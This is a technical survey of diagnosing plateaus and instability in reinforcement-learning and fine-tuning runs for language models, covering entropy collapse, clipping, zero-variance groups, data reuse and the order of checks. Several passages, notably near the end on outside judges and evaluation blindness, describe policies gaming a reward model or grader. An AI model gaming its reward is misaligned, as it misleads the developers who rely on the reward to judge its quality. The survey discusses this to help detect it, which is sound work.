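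*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies updates on tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of the fall in entropy. *UloRL* (2025) attributes the fall to continued training on tokens the model has already mastered, and found that entropy rose when those tokens were left out of the update. Clipping also contributes. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averaged three seeds per setting and found that the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it. The upper limit restrains rare tokens most, since a token with probability 0.01 reaches it at just 0.012. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) argues that the collapse has a deeper cause that doesn't depend on any one algorithm. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token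 Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) attributes the collapse partly to the order and difficulty of the training prompts.

Entropy collapse is hard to fix, as the five versions of Verma's search agent show. In the first, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and learning stopped. The second and third added a bonus for high entropy. A small bonus didn't prevent the collapse, and a large one made entropy explode and the outputs incoherent. Verma concludes that no fixed bonus can work. Two versions aren't enough to establish that, but *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* also reports that a fixed coefficient isn't enough. The fourth version raised the upper clipping limit, which only delayed the collapse. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that raising the sampling temperature also delays the collapse without preventing it.

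The fifth version used Clip-Cov, which finds tokens with both a high probability and a high advantage and blocks the update on the most extreme of them, in this case 2 in every 10,000. Entropy fluctuated, then declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64 at step 750. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on Natural Questions and 5.6 on TriviaQA. With about 36 questions per dataset, those gains amount to about three questions and two questions respectively and could easily be chance, so the steadier entropy is the clearer result.

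Clip-Cov may not keep longer runs stable. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Clip-Cov, and its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Outputs ran to the length limit, and the share with a boxed answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly all the rollouts were then failing, so most updates had no reward differences to learn from and no tokens for Clip-Cov to block, and the run couldn't recover. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the same method had the best average score of its group, so Clip-Cov doesn't always fail this way.

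Token entropy can also miss a loss of variety in strategy, since a model may vary its wording while always using the same approach. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, attribute late collapse to this narrowing. They found that different strategies were harder to obtain by prompting after training. In four of Verma's runs, the number of searches per question became erratic about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma treats 1.5 times the normal number as a warning, but calls this a rule of thumb for that agent.

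### Instability in supervised fine-tuning

SFT has no rollouts, so staleness and engine mismatch can't destabilise it. The most likely causes are the learning rate, a bad batch and the loss mask, which marks the tokens the model should learn to produce.

If the learning rate is too high, the loss may spike repeatedly or settle above its earlier level, and the model may lose skills it already had. If it is too low, the loss barely changes, which can look as if the model has learned all it can from the data. A single spike may instead come from a corrupt or unusual batch. Reloading the last checkpoint before the spike and skipping that batch can test this. If the spike disappears, the next step is to inspect the batch. If it returns at about the same step on different data, the next step is to test a lower learning rate.

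A wrong mask is harder to notice because the loss can look excellent. If a training example contains 200 tokens written by the model and 1,800 returned by a search tool, then without a mask 90% of the loss comes from the tool's text. The loss falls as the model learns to predict search results, but the skill the developers wanted may not improve. Verma lists the same mistake in RL, where the signs are a falling held-out score and outputs that repeat retrieved text. Developers can check for this in minutes by printing and reading a few examples with every token that counts towards the loss highlighted.

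### Signals with more than one meaning

Entropy is the most ambiguous signal, because it also falls when a model becomes justifiably confident. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the GTPO method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71.0% on MATH-500. Absolute entropy levels don't transfer between runs. Verma's stable fifth version had about four times the entropy that the first version started with. A fall in entropy is more worrying if the held-out score has stopped rising and the rollouts for each prompt are becoming more alike.

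The clipped share also depends on the method, so it is only useful for comparing stretches of the same run or runs with the same method. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, GSPO clipped between 8.5% and 15.3% of tokens without abnormal growth in mismatch, while the less stable GRPO runs clipped less than 0.4%.

Longer outputs may mean that the model is reasoning more, that it has begun to ramble, or that the loss favours length. The effect of length on the loss depends on how the loss is averaged. Averaging over all tokens gives a 900-token answer nine times the influence of a 100-token one. Averaging within each answer first gives both answers equal influence, so each token in the longer one gets a ninth of the weight, and a long wrong answer receives a weaker penalty per token. Verma mistakenly attributes this weaker penalty to averaging over all tokens.

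| Suspected fault | Early signal | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Steps too large | Gradient norm and movement per update rise | An unusual batch |
| Stale rollouts | Clipped share rises with rollout age | Learning rate too high |
| Trainer–engine mismatch | Mismatch ratios spread before any update | More unlikely tokens in the outputs |
| Changing experts | Extreme ratios where expert choices differ | A low-precision engine |
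| Entropy collapse | Rollouts for a prompt become alike | The model has mastered the prompts |
| Entropy explosion | Entropy and output length rise together | Legitimate exploration |

### Restarting with one change

Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the trouble began, with only the suspected setting changed, can confirm the cause. Some suspicions can first be checked with less compute. Scoring the same saved rollouts with the trainer and the engine, using the same weights, shows whether there is a mismatch between them. Comparing the trainer's weights directly with the engine's shows whether a weight copy failed.

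The changed restart needs an unchanged one as a control, because a collapse may not repeat, as with the Gemma 4 run in the first section. Both restarts should also load the optimiser's saved state, since resetting it is itself a change. If three unchanged restarts collapse and three changed ones survive, the result is fairly convincing, because if the setting made no difference, three collapses among six runs would all fall in the unchanged group only one time in 20.

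The change to try depends on the suspected cause. Halving the learning rate tests the step size, making one update on each fresh batch without changing the batch size tests for staleness, and switching to a full-precision engine or adding a capped correction tests for mismatch. The restarted runs should go well past the step at which the original failed, since a higher temperature or a looser clipping limit may only postpone a collapse.

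The starting checkpoint also affects the test result. Dong and colleagues found that going back to earlier checkpoints or changing the data batches didn't prevent collapse, and they describe a feedback loop in which mismatch distorts the objective and the distorted objective increases the mismatch. A checkpoint with a healthy reward may already be in that loop, so it is safer to choose one from before the mismatch began to grow. If the changed run still collapses, it is also safer to repeat the test from an earlier point before ruling out the setting. If both versions stay stable and level off at the same score, the setting didn't stop the model from learning.

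## Has the training data stopped teaching the model anything?

A run with an accurate grader and stable updates can still level off if its prompts or examples no longer give the model anything to learn from. In GRPO, a prompt provides no learning signal when all its rollouts earn the same reward. With a pass/fail reward, the chance of this follows from the model's success rate.

### How often a group gives no signal

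Suppose the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, and the trainer samples $G$ independent rollouts. They all pass with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. Only one of these can happen, so the chance of a zero-variance group is

$$P(\text{no signal}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts and a success rate of 0.5, the chance that all eight pass or all eight fail is $2 \times 0.5^8$, or about 0.8%. The chance rises to 66% at a success rate of 0.95, nearly all from groups that all pass, and to 85% at 0.02, nearly all from groups that all fail.

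| Success rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 0.02 | 85% | 72% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 4% |

Mixed groups also differ in how much they change the model. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that, ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, the size of a prompt's update is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, where $k$ of the prompt's $G$ rollouts pass. With eight rollouts, the standard deviation is 0.5 for four passes, 0.33 for one, and zero for none.

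Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that records how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. With eight rollouts per prompt, 44% of groups would give no signal, and with 64 rollouts 17% still would. They add that the 11.2% of problems the model never or always solved give no signal at any group size. Their claim is probably too pessimistic, because a problem with a true success rate of 1% has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts.

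The average reward doesn't show how many groups give a training signal. If the policy solves every prompt half the time, the average reward is 0.5 and almost every group of eight contains both successes and failures. If it solves half the prompts 98% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, the average is still 0.5, but 85% of groups give no signal, so the model learns from only about 76 prompts in a batch of 512.

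Zero-variance groups add nothing to the gradient, so they cause no loss spikes or extreme importance ratios, and the optimiser still looks healthy. The gradient gets smaller and, as *DAPO* points out, noisier, while the reward stays flat. A model that has finished learning could produce the same graph. It is useful to log the share of groups in which every rollout passes separately from the share in which every rollout fails, because a high share of passing groups calls for harder prompts and a high share of failing groups calls for easier ones.

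This count can miss the problem when the reward has several parts. If all eight rollouts fail a problem but one earns 0.1 for correct formatting, the group's rewards differ. Because GRPO divides by their standard deviation, the well-formatted failure gets an advantage of about +2.6, the same as a lone correct answer would get. The resulting update teaches only formatting. Developers should therefore calculate the two shares from correctness alone.

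### Replacing the groups that teach nothing

*DAPO* introduced dynamic sampling, which discards every group whose rollouts all pass or all fail and draws more prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. In its experiments with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the share of prompts whose rollouts were all correct kept rising during training. Adding dynamic sampling raised the AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of the five changes to the recipe. But it was added last, so the result doesn't show how much it would help without the other four.

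The amount of extra sampling depends on how many groups the trainer discards. If 44% give no signal, filling a batch takes about 1.8 times as many groups, and at 85% it takes nearly seven times as many. *DAPO* reports little effect on total training time, because a few very long rollouts dominated generation time and the model needed fewer steps. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that comparing runs by step makes dynamic sampling look more efficient than it is, because reported steps usually count only updates, while the amount of sampling may be several times higher. It also considers a version that keeps sampling one prompt until it has both a pass and a failure, which takes $\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$ rollouts on average. That is 3 rollouts at a success rate of 0.5 but about 50 at 0.02.

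Versions that need less compute also work. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare RL recipes, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. Leaving zero-variance prompts out of the loss average, without replacing them, raised the estimated level at which the run would plateau. So did permanently removing any prompt that the policy had solved at least 90% of the time. Permanent removal assumes that easy prompts stay easy, so it is worth occasionally retesting a few of the removed prompts to check for forgetting.

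*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found the opposite. Accuracy peaked at around step 75, after which the run with dynamic sampling improved less than the run without it. The paper suggests that dynamic sampling may remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones to compare. That doesn't match *DAPO*'s rule, which keeps or discards a whole group, so the result may depend on the implementation. The result is still a reason to test dynamic sampling on the run being diagnosed.

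Under dynamic sampling, the trainer discards groups from prompts the policy has mastered, so the average reward of the kept groups can't be used to tell whether the policy has mastered most prompts. The main evidence of a data plateau is instead the number of discarded groups. If that number keeps rising and each batch takes longer to fill, the pool is running out of useful prompts.

### Exhausted prompts and unreachable tasks

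To find out whether the prompts are too easy or too hard, developers can pick a few hundred at random, sample about 32 rollouts for each from the current checkpoint, and plot the success rates. They can't rely on the dataset's difficulty labels. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao et al., 2026) explains that the same problem may be too hard for one model, useful for another and already mastered by a third. The success rate also depends on the temperature, the grader and the checkpoint, so an old measurement of the same model may no longer apply.

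If most rates are above 0.9, the policy has probably learned all it can from the current pool of prompts. Continuing from the same checkpoint with harder prompts tests this, since learning should resume if the pool was the problem.

A cluster of prompts with no successes is harder to interpret. If none of $n$ rollouts succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about $3/n$ (the upper end of a 95% interval). Zero out of 32 is compatible with a rate of 9%, while zero out of 1,000 puts the limit at 0.3%. Sampling more rollouts on these prompts helps distinguish rare success from no detectable success. At a true rate of 0.5%, only 4% of groups of eight contain a success, but 27% of groups of 64 do, so larger groups would give the model something to learn from.

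Enlarging the groups makes sense only for hard prompts. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt the model solves half the time needs 11 rollouts to get 95% of the update that a very large group would give, while one it solves 5% of the time needs 69. Using fewer prompts so that every group can be larger seems to gain little. Khatri and colleagues varied the group size from 8 to 32 with the total batch fixed, and their training curves hardly changed.

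If a thousand rollouts produce no successes, the first step is to check that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts a correct answer. For runs where the reward is above zero but the solve rate is flat, Verma similarly recommends first checking whether the model can solve the task at all and how rarely it receives the reward. If the task and grader are sound but the model still can't solve the task, the options include easier versions, partial credit for intermediate steps, and SFT on worked solutions.

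But a lack of successes doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. GRPO can only reinforce what the policy samples. If the policy never samples the approach a task needs, every rollout fails and the prompts look too hard, even if the model could carry out that approach. Possible causes include entropy collapse, a habit from earlier training, and a prompt that steers the model away from the approach. In a milder case, a policy that always uses a method with a 60% success rate produces plenty of mixed groups but may level off because it never samples a better method.

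A short experiment can test for this failure to explore. Developers can name the missing approach in the prompt, supply the first few steps of a solution, or fine-tune a copy of the model on a handful of demonstrations. If the success rate then jumps on other problems of the same kind, the model could use the approach but wasn't sampling it, so more such prompts would not have helped. If the success rate doesn't jump, the result is less informative, because the hint may have been poor.

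### How often a run can reuse its data

Reusing prompts does less harm in RL than one might expect, because the policy writes new rollouts each time a prompt is repeated. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested this by varying the number of unique problems while keeping the total number of training samples, the mix of difficulties and the order of training the same. A run might use 10,000 problems once or 1,000 problems ten times. Performance depended mainly on the total amount of training, and moderate reuse worked well.

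Too much reuse can still cause overfitting. *DAPO* reports that the final training reward often had little correlation with validation accuracy and attributes this to overfitting. The test on new prompts described earlier detects overfitting more clearly if the new prompts are as difficult as the training prompts, judged by the starting model's success rates. Suppose the starting model solved 40% of each set. If the current model solves 85% of the training prompts and 60% of the new ones, 25 points of its 45-point gain don't carry over to new prompts. A difference in difficulty can't explain this gap, though it can explain a low coupling ratio.

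Such a gap shows that the model has overfitted, but not that overfitting caused the stall. To test that, an engineer can restart the run twice from the same checkpoint, once with the old prompts and once with new prompts of matched difficulty. If only the new prompts improve the held-out score, the model had stopped learning anything useful from the old ones.

SFT repeats the same tokens on every pass, so memorisation is a more obvious risk. The usual test compares the training loss with the validation loss. If both are falling, the model is still learning from the data. If the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss rises, the model is memorising. If both are flat and well above zero, the learning rate may be too low, or the examples may contain variation that the model can't predict.

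For long reasoning examples, however, a rising validation loss is not enough reason to stop training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models with many passes over small datasets. The training loss approached zero and the validation loss rose substantially, yet accuracy on reasoning benchmarks kept improving as the number of passes increased, and levelled off only when the models had almost fully memorised the examples.

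The paper found no definite cause, but more accurate models also finished their answers more often, so some of the gain may come from learning when to stop. The conflict could also come partly from how the loss is calculated. If a model gives every reference token a probability of 0.5, its average loss is 0.69. If it moves to 0.9 on four-fifths of the tokens and 0.01 on the rest, its loss rises to about 1.0, even though it now gives most of the text a higher probability. A solution can be written in many valid ways, so a model can give the reference wording a low probability and still answer correctly. Developers should therefore track the loss and also generate and grade answers to held-out tasks after each pass.

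There is no general limit on how many passes over the training data are useful. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites evidence that returns from repeating pretraining data diminish after about four passes, but also cites a report of gains for up to 12 passes on synthetic data. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) continued pretraining on a small mathematics corpus for up to 180 passes. Accuracy rose at first, then fell as the model kept improving on predictable tokens but got worse on uncertain ones. Both papers studied pretraining, so their numbers are not limits for SFT or RL, but the later drop in accuracy is a reason to save checkpoints throughout a run with many passes.

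### Has the model or the method reached its limit?

If groups are still mixed and new prompts don't help, the model or the training method may be the limit. Pass@k at large k helps distinguish the two. Suppose a stalled checkpoint solves 50% of held-out problems on the first attempt and 80% within 256 attempts. It can solve many of the problems it usually fails, so a better method might teach it to solve them more reliably. If it solves only 53% within 256 attempts, RL has few correct solutions to reinforce on the problems it still fails.

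Changing the method can raise the plateau even with the same model and data. When Khatri and colleagues used higher numerical precision in the model's final layer, the estimated ceiling on held-out problems rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once they had adopted the rest of their improved recipe, so fixing one part of the method may remove a limit that seemed to come from another. A larger model also had a higher ceiling and outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute.

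Results at large values of k can be misleading because lucky guesses count as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Reading some of the successful solutions, or grading their reasoning, helps identify lucky guesses.

### Does RL create new ability?

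Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model new abilities or mainly makes it more reliable at things it could already do. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the main positions. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts at each problem, but fewer when given many. ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps, reported that prolonged RL widened the range of problems the model could solve. Wen and colleagues found that the comparison between RL-trained and base models can change if the grader checks the reasoning as well as the final answer.

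Accuracy can rise while coverage falls. Suppose a base model solves 60% of problems half the time and the other 40% once in a hundred attempts. Its first-attempt accuracy is about 30%, and it solves practically every problem within 1,024 attempts. If RL raises the success rate on the first set to 95% and lowers it to zero on the second, first-attempt accuracy rises to 57%, but the model can solve only 60% of the problems, however many attempts it gets.

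If RL only makes existing ability more reliable, first-attempt accuracy should plateau below the share of problems that the base model could solve with many attempts. More RL of the same kind would then add little, and further progress would need a stronger base model or SFT on solutions from elsewhere. If RL can create new ability, the plateau may be temporary, and with longer training on suitable tasks the model should start to solve problems that the base model failed in every attempt.

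Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps and compared pass@1 with pass@1024. Most often, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, the Qwen model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on CodeContests, a set of programming problems. An apparent limit of the model may therefore come from the training mixture.

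They also compared the strategies used in 16 solutions per question before and after RL. The average number of different strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the RL model's solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's solutions compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the RL model's 16 used a faster binary search.

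This is weaker evidence of new ability than it sounds, because 16 samples often miss a rare strategy. A strategy that the base model used 2% of the time would have a 72% chance of not appearing in them. Cheng and colleagues also prove that pass@k can rise or fall when RL only changes how often the policy uses strategies it already has. Their mathematical model assumes a fixed set of strategies, so the proof shows that the results can be explained without new strategies, but it doesn't rule out RL creating them.

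The difference matters less for diagnosis than in theory. A strategy that the base model would use once in a million attempts is out of reach for a run with 16 rollouts per prompt, just like one it could never use. The practical test is to collect problems that the base model failed in, say, 1,000 attempts, and track pass@k on them during the plateau. If pass@k is rising, the run is still extending what the model can do within that budget, and there is a case for continuing.

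### Predicting the plateau from an early curve

Developers would rather know where a run will level off before paying for all of it. Khatri and colleagues fit the pass rate on held-out problems, $R_C$, to an S-shaped function of the compute used so far, $C$:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Leaving out the first 1,500 or so GPU-hours made the fits more stable. Fits to the first 8,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest of 16,000-hour runs, and a fit to the first 50,000 hours of a 100,000-hour run predicted the remainder. Across three runs of the same recipe, the estimated ceiling varied by about ±0.02, so a smaller difference between recipes is little evidence that their ceilings differ.

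These predictions extended to about twice the compute used for the fit, and they worked for recipes that remained stable. A fit from much earlier can't identify the ceiling because, when $C$ is far below $C_{\text{mid}}$, the gain is approximately $(A - R_0)(C/C_{\text{mid}})^B$. A high ceiling with a late midpoint then looks almost the same as a low ceiling with an early one.

For example, when $B$ is 1, a run that will eventually gain 30 points and has its midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours gains 5.0 points in its first 2,000 GPU-hours. A run that will eventually gain 60 points and has its midpoint at 20,000 gains 5.5 in the same time. Khatri and colleagues' evaluation, with 1,000 problems and 16 attempts at each, has a sampling error of up to 0.4 points, so it would be hard to tell the runs apart from a single measurement. After 100,000 GPU-hours, the first run would have gained 27 points and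 the second 50.

Cheng and colleagues had the same difficulty. They fitted both the S-shaped curve and a curve with no ceiling to the first 200 steps of two Qwen runs, and both fitted almost perfectly, with an average $R^2$ above 0.99. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the curve with no ceiling, while the run on mathematics and code began to level off. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning tasks than for mathematics.

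### When learning starts late

A slow start can also look like a plateau. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, raising the output limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. Larger batches had a similar effect. Runs with small batches looked better at first but stopped improving on other benchmarks, while their scores on held-out problems from the training set kept rising. A short trial would therefore favour the setting that stalls sooner.

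Rare successes can produce a longer flat stretch. In Bay and Yearick's simplified model, where each prompt has its own success rate and the groups are large, the log-odds of success rise at a rate proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Under that rule, raising the success rate from 0.1% to 10% takes about five times as long as raising it from 10% to 90%. Small groups make the early part even longer, because most of them contain no success. The reward would therefore stay near zero for most of the run and then rise quickly. The grader exploit described earlier was similarly rare before it spread.

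Counting successes on the hardest prompts can show this kind of learning before the average reward moves. If the policy solved them 4 times in one stretch of 100 steps and 40 times in the next, with the same number of rollouts, it is learning even though the reward graph looks flat. If the count stays at zero, the model isn't learning from those prompts. Progress on easier prompts may still help the model solve them later, so the run is worth continuing only if the success rate on related, easier prompts is rising.

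## In what order should the causes be checked?

When a run stalls, several causes usually look possible, and testing each one fully could take more compute than the training did. A workable order is to save the state of the run and rule out crashes, then check the evaluation, contamination, the reward, the optimiser and the training data, in that order.

### Why this order

Most checks depend on something an earlier check has validated. A test of new prompts compares held-out scores, so a faulty evaluation would invalidate the result. Deciding whether a rising reward is false requires an independent measure of quality, which a test the model has memorised can't provide. The share of zero-variance groups depends on the grader, because a prompt the model solves half the time can look mastered if the grader also passes the wrong answers.

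Cost favours the same order. Suppose a run has one fault, and check $i$ costs $c_i$ and has a probability $p_i$ of finding it. Doing check A before check B has an expected cost of

$$c_A + (1 - p_A)\,c_B$$

and comparing this with the cost of the reverse order shows that A should come first whenever $p_A/c_A$ is greater than $p_B/c_B$. If reading rollouts takes an hour and has a 10% chance of finding the fault, while a restart takes 100 hours and has a 40% chance, reading first costs 91 hours on average and restarting first costs 100.6. The cheap check should come first even though it is four times less likely to succeed.

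Checks on the evaluation, contamination and the reward mostly need saved files, some extra evaluation and a few hours of reading. Optimiser and data faults also leave traces in the logs, but confirming them usually takes a restart. A team should therefore finish every check that needs no new training before it starts any new training.

Saving the run comes first because later work can overwrite the evidence. walkinglabs recommends keeping the configuration, random seed, code version, logs and evaluation commands, along with the best-scoring, last and any failed checkpoints. Verma also recommends saving digital fingerprints of the chat template and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so that an accidental change shows up as a one-line difference between two records. The rollouts are worth saving too, because several later checks consist of rescoring them.

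The records may also show that the run did not do what its developers intended. *LocusRL* (2026), a study of language models in competitive games, describes a case in which values in the training log contradicted the stated update method. Until such a conflict is resolved, an explanation based on the stated method may not apply to the actual run. Checks for infrastructure faults also belong at this stage, because a full disk or a memory leak can end a healthy run.

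### When to start with the optimiser

If gradients explode or invalid numbers appear, the order changes, and the team should stop the run, return to the last healthy checkpoint and inspect the optimiser first. A few more updates could destroy the policy, and its rollouts would then be of little use for diagnosing problems with the grader or the prompts. walkinglabs does this in a worked case where the reward drops sharply, KL divergence spikes and about half the samples stay over the clipping limit. Its remedies are to roll back, lower the learning rate, make fewer passes over each batch, stop updating when KL divergence passes a target, and check the scale of the rewards and advantages.

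The fault may be elsewhere even if the optimiser is the first thing to check. Verma describes invalid values that looked like a numerical precision problem but came from a bug in the data or the loss mask. Finding the first invalid value and the batch that produced it is a better first step than changing the precision.

Low entropy by itself doesn't justify the exception. Verma's proposed monitor stops a run at once for invalid numbers or exploding importance ratios. When entropy is low, it saves a checkpoint and issues a warning, and it stops the run only if rewards within groups have also stopped varying and the held-out score isn't rising. Verma proposed this rule because someone had stopped a mixture-of-experts run for low entropy while its validation score was still climbing. After a restart, the run reached the best validation result in its comparison.

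### What published guides recommend

walkinglabs works from the outside in, starting with the environment and data, then the evaluation, the reward and the algorithm. By "environment and data" it means whether the parts are correctly connected, for example whether the program handles the end of a task properly and whether rewards have the right sign. Prompts that no longer teach the model anything are a separate matter, so this sequence is close to the one recommended here.

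Verma puts data first, by asking whether the starting model solves almost none or almost all of the tasks. Next come the reward, the evaluation, the connections between software components, the infrastructure and the configuration. Verma considers changing the algorithm only after these. Each has a quick test, so the exact order matters little. The drawback is that the reward comes before the evaluation. Verma treats a reward that rises while the task score falls as a sign of a bad reward, which is useful only if the task score is sound.

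For the narrower case of a rising reward and declining quality, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends plotting output length, checking whether KL divergence exceeds 15, measuring the variety of three-word sequences, reading the 20 highest-scoring responses and finally comparing the model with its SFT starting point on held-out prompts. That comparison would be more useful at the beginning, because it shows whether quality has declined at all. The guide also treats a flat or falling result on the held-out prompts as confirmation that the model is exploiting the reward, although overfitting and a mismatched chat template can produce the same result. The KL limit is hard to transfer between tasks, because an output's total KL grows with its length. An average of 0.03 per token adds up to 15 over 500 tokens and 60 over 2,000.

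None of these guides tests its order against another, and no published experiment appears to have done so. An experiment could plant known faults in training runs and measure how much time and compute each order needs to find them. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, built 768 runs with injected faults, which could supply part of the material. Those faults affect rewards, outputs, optimisation, credit assignment and tool use, but don't include contamination or exhausted prompts. The case for any particular order therefore rests on reasoning like that above, and a team's own experience can outweigh it. For example, a team whose last five stalls all came from the same answer extractor has good reason to check the extractor first.

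### Telling the causes apart

The table sets out what usually points to each cause, what else can look the same, and what would settle the matter.

| Cause | Signals | Look-alike | Confirming intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | Reward flat from the start, with no error message | A task that is too hard | Run a known correct answer through the grader, then train on a few easy prompts |
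| Faulty evaluation | Scores change with the settings, including the starting model's | A real change in the model | Re-evaluate both checkpoints with identical, corrected settings |
| Contamination | Gains on old test items but not on fresh ones | Fresh items that are harder | Compare gains on fresh items of matched difficulty |
| Reward gaming | Reviewers reject more of the rewarded rollouts | A strict or mistaken reviewer | Restart from before the gaming with a repaired grader |
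| Unstable optimisation | Mismatch ratios spread, gradients spike or entropy collapses | One unusual batch, or a policy that has mastered its prompts | Restart with one setting changed, beside an unchanged control |
| Overfitted prompts | Real success rises on training prompts but not on new ones | New prompts that are harder | Restart with new prompts of matched difficulty |
| Exhausted prompts | More zero-variance groups while updates look healthy | A grader that passes everything | Regrade saved rollouts, then continue with more suitable prompts |

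### Faults that the usual graphs miss

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes failures that leave every monitored measurement looking normal. Bajaj calls this blindness incidental if the available signals could reveal the failure but nobody has set up the measurement, and structural if no measurement of those signals could reveal it. A structural case needs a new source of evidence, such as human review.

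The paper gives four examples from training that a team would miss if it watched only the loss, the reward and a benchmark. Three are familiar: a policy that games a learned reward model, fine-tuning data that overlap with the benchmark, and a policy that collapses into a narrow set of high-scoring outputs. The fourth is a bug that Bajaj reports in TRL, an open-source training library from Hugging Face. With one setting, the code corrected the KL penalty using the average importance ratio of the whole output instead of each token's own ratio. If two tokens have ratios of 0.5 and 1.5, the average is 1.0, so both get the same weight, although the second should get three times as much as the first. According to Bajaj, the loss fell and the reward rose as usual, and no one noticed the bug until a contributor compared the code with a published specification.

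Bajaj classes the bug as structural but also lists an audit of the per-token ratios as a way to detect it, so "incidental" is the better label. The same is true of the narrow policy, which anyone who logs entropy or compares the rollouts for one prompt has a good chance of noticing. Whether a fault is invisible depends on what the team measures, so it helps to ask, for each suspected cause, which of the current graphs would look different if it were present. If none would, normal graphs are no evidence against that cause.

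Comparing each part of the software with a trusted reference can expose many such faults before a long run. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this at Amazon. The system fills every parameter with an invalid value before it loads a model, so any parameter the loading code skips is obvious. To check the export code, it trains for one step at a learning rate of zero, after which the exported weights must match the originals exactly. It also recalculates the loss and the weight update at higher precision.

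Wen and colleagues found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, and 32 of them produced no visible failure. We can't tell from these figures what share of training runs is affected, because the system's developers did the counting and a fault that occurs in two frameworks counts twice. But the figures show that a falling loss is poor evidence of correct software. The three checks just described need at most one training step, so they belong near the start.

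### Comparing the reward with outside judges

Once the evaluation is reliable, a simple way to sort failures is to ask whether the reward and an independent judge moved in the same direction. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, applies this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a model trained on people's preferences. The method compares the answers to the same prompt at two successive checkpoints. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, also rate each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10. The Anthropic judge determines the main label:

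- Reward and judge both rise: stable alignment.
- Reward rises and judge falls: reward hacking.
- Both fall: optimisation collapse.
- Reward falls and judge rises: proxy under-alignment, meaning that the reward model missed an improvement.
- Neither moves: conservative stagnation.
- Only one moves: mixed or ambiguous.

A separate label, evaluator gaming, marks cases where the two judges move in opposite directions.

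The study used small policies, about the size of GPT-2, and saved answers to 64 prompts, which gave 1,920 comparisons. Reward hacking was most common with "aggressive" PPO, which had no KL penalty, where it accounted for 37 of 256 comparisons (14.45%, 95% interval 10.2% to 18.8%). A variant that subtracted the reward model's uncertainty from the reward had rates of 11.3% and 10.9% at two strengths. The intervals for both reductions include zero, so the variant may not have helped.

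Noise could produce most of these labels. Under aggressive PPO, the reward and the judge score both moved in 120 comparisons. In 37 of these, the reward rose and the judge score fell, which counted as reward hacking, but in 30 the opposite happened. If the two scores had moved independently, about 34 of the 120 would have counted as reward hacking. The rules count almost any movement, however small, and the judges rated each answer only once. When Abahana ignored changes smaller than 0.2, reward-hacking cases across the whole study fell from 127 to 86. The 14.45% therefore measures how often the reward rose while the judge score fell, and only part of it, if any, is evidence of a policy exploiting its reward model.

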